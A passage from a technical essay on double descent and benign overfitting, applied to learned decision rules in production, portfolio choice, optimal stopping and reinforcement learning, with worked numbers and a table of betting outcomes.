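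However, this bound cannot explain why interpolating noise is sometimes harmless. Reproducing the random part of demand for n products takes about n bits, so the square root in the bound is at least about 0.59 for any sample size. For the producer, whose loss can reach 9, the bound would allow a gap of more than 5, while the actual gap with 10,000 irrelevant quantities is 0.255. Wilson uses "benign overfitting" more broadly, for models that could fit pure noise but predict well when the data have a simple structure. His bounds help explain why such models predict well, while the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues covers rules that actually fit noise.

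The two sides mostly agree on the mathematics but disagree about one measure. Wilson explains the second descent partly by a fall in effective dimensionality, which counts the directions in which the data determine the parameters. Curth and colleagues object that this measure does not fall beyond the threshold in linear regression. Neither position undermines the split into bias and variance, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also stresses, but more parameters do not always mean more variance.

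### Recent evidence on large models

According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), the second descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models and image transformers improve with size, possibly because of early stopping and other common training practices. Wilson adds that many large language models have too few parameters to fit their training data exactly.

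The peak is easier to produce with deliberately noisy data. *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026) reports it for image networks trained with 20% of the labels randomised. Averaging the predicted probabilities of eight sampled networks removed the peak in one measure of loss, which suggests that it was mostly due to variance. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that in models that generate images, bias also began to rise before the peak, and that in the largest models bias and variance contributed comparable amounts to the remaining error. Researchers can calculate the whole curve for linear regression and some related models, but *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) concludes that a complete theory is still missing.

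Results from finance are closer to the problem of learning decision rules, and they are mixed. *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (2026) re-examines a model that predicted stock market returns from a very large number of random features. The plain historical average predicted returns better than the model did. The model appeared able to time the market because it was correlated with that average, and this correlation arose because the features had not been centred around zero.

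*The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity* (2026) is more favourable to large models. It compares two portfolio rules fitted to 180 months of data, one that spreads its weight over all the features and one that selects a few. As the number of features grew, the average return of the first levelled off while the second kept improving. The second achieved the higher Sharpe ratio only when there were more than 1,000 features per month of data, or 180,000 in total. How a learner chooses among interpolating rules can therefore matter a great deal.

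### Interpolation and the loss of adaptedness

Reppen and Soner contrast their problem with this research on the benefits of interpolation. They argue that in a dynamic setting, overfitting makes decisions violate their most important restriction, adaptedness, which requires them to use only the information available when they are made.

But the production problem, one of their own examples, is a regression, and every interpolating rule for it loses its adaptedness on the training records. The rule with one bin per record and the rule with 10,000 irrelevant quantities both lose it, yet their expected losses are 0.50 and 0.255. Losing adaptedness therefore doesn't determine how well a rule does on new products.

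Matching past demand exactly would be correct if later orders contained no noise. If they do contain noise, the number of features and the training method determine how much of it carries over to new products. Having many features hurt in Reppen and Soner's experiment with 100 stocks, because it made the records easier to memorise, but helped in the minimum-norm example, because it diluted the noise.

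The loss function matters too. The producer has no reason to make more than the recorded demand, because that would increase the in-sample loss. For the investor, however, a larger bet in the right direction always raises in-sample utility. The table extends the earlier example of a $5 bet on one stock to other limits. It shows certainty equivalents for an investor who always bets the largest amount allowed.

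| Largest bet allowed | Training records | Fresh records |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0.34 | −$0.05 |
| $5 | $1.23 | −$2.52 |
| $10 | $1.83 | −$10.46 |

The rule predicts what comes next in its training data equally well in all three rows. With a limit of $1, the investor does only slightly worse than by staying out of the market, but a limit of $10 leads to disastrous losses.

Reppen and Soner's concern is more serious when there are several decisions. Suppose the contract holder is offered 11.2 today instead of 10.5. The later payoffs are still 8 or 12 tomorrow and 7 or 13 the day after, and some detail observed tomorrow identifies each training record. A flexible rule can then take the higher of the two later payoffs on every record, for an average of 11.5, so empirical risk minimisation selects a rule that waits instead of taking the 11.2. On a new contract, waiting is worth at most 11. The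 holder therefore loses at least 0.2 on average by waiting, even if the rule for tomorrow is perfect everywhere except at the memorised records. This is an extreme form of foresight bias, and more records would not remove it. Interpolation that is harmless for the last decision can therefore make an earlier decision worse. Reppen and Soner's experiments do not test this, because their investor makes only one real decision.

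### Very large networks as decision rules

Direct tests of double descent in control and reinforcement learning seem rare. Veselý, Todorov and Sabatelli (2025), in *On The Presence of Double-Descent in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, knew of no earlier study characterising it in deep reinforcement learning. They point out that a learner gathering its own data has no fixed training set, and that its training loss can rise even as its decisions improve.

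Veselý and colleagues trained five networks, the largest with three layers of 128 units, on Frozen Lake, a simple grid game. They tracked policy entropy, which measures how randomly a policy chooses its actions. The smallest networks became almost deterministic within 2,000 games, while the largest stayed more random for much longer before settling down. The researchers interpret this as preliminary evidence of double descent. But entropy doesn't measure performance on new problems, and a policy can become deterministic and still be poor. They acknowledge that they haven't yet tested whether the networks generalise better.

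Offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed data set, which should make such a test easier. *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025), a survey, describes a study by Kumar and colleagues that trained a single policy on stored records of 40 Atari games. Performance improved with network size up to 80 million parameters and exceeded the human benchmark. This is good evidence that large networks can learn useful decision rules, but the survey does not report whether the networks fit the records exactly or whether error peaked at an intermediate size.

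The failures that Park and colleagues observed on long robot tasks do not settle the question either. Their standard networks had four layers of 1,024 units, or roughly three million parameters, while the largest data sets contained a billion recorded steps. Even a network 35 times larger would have had only about one parameter for every nine steps.
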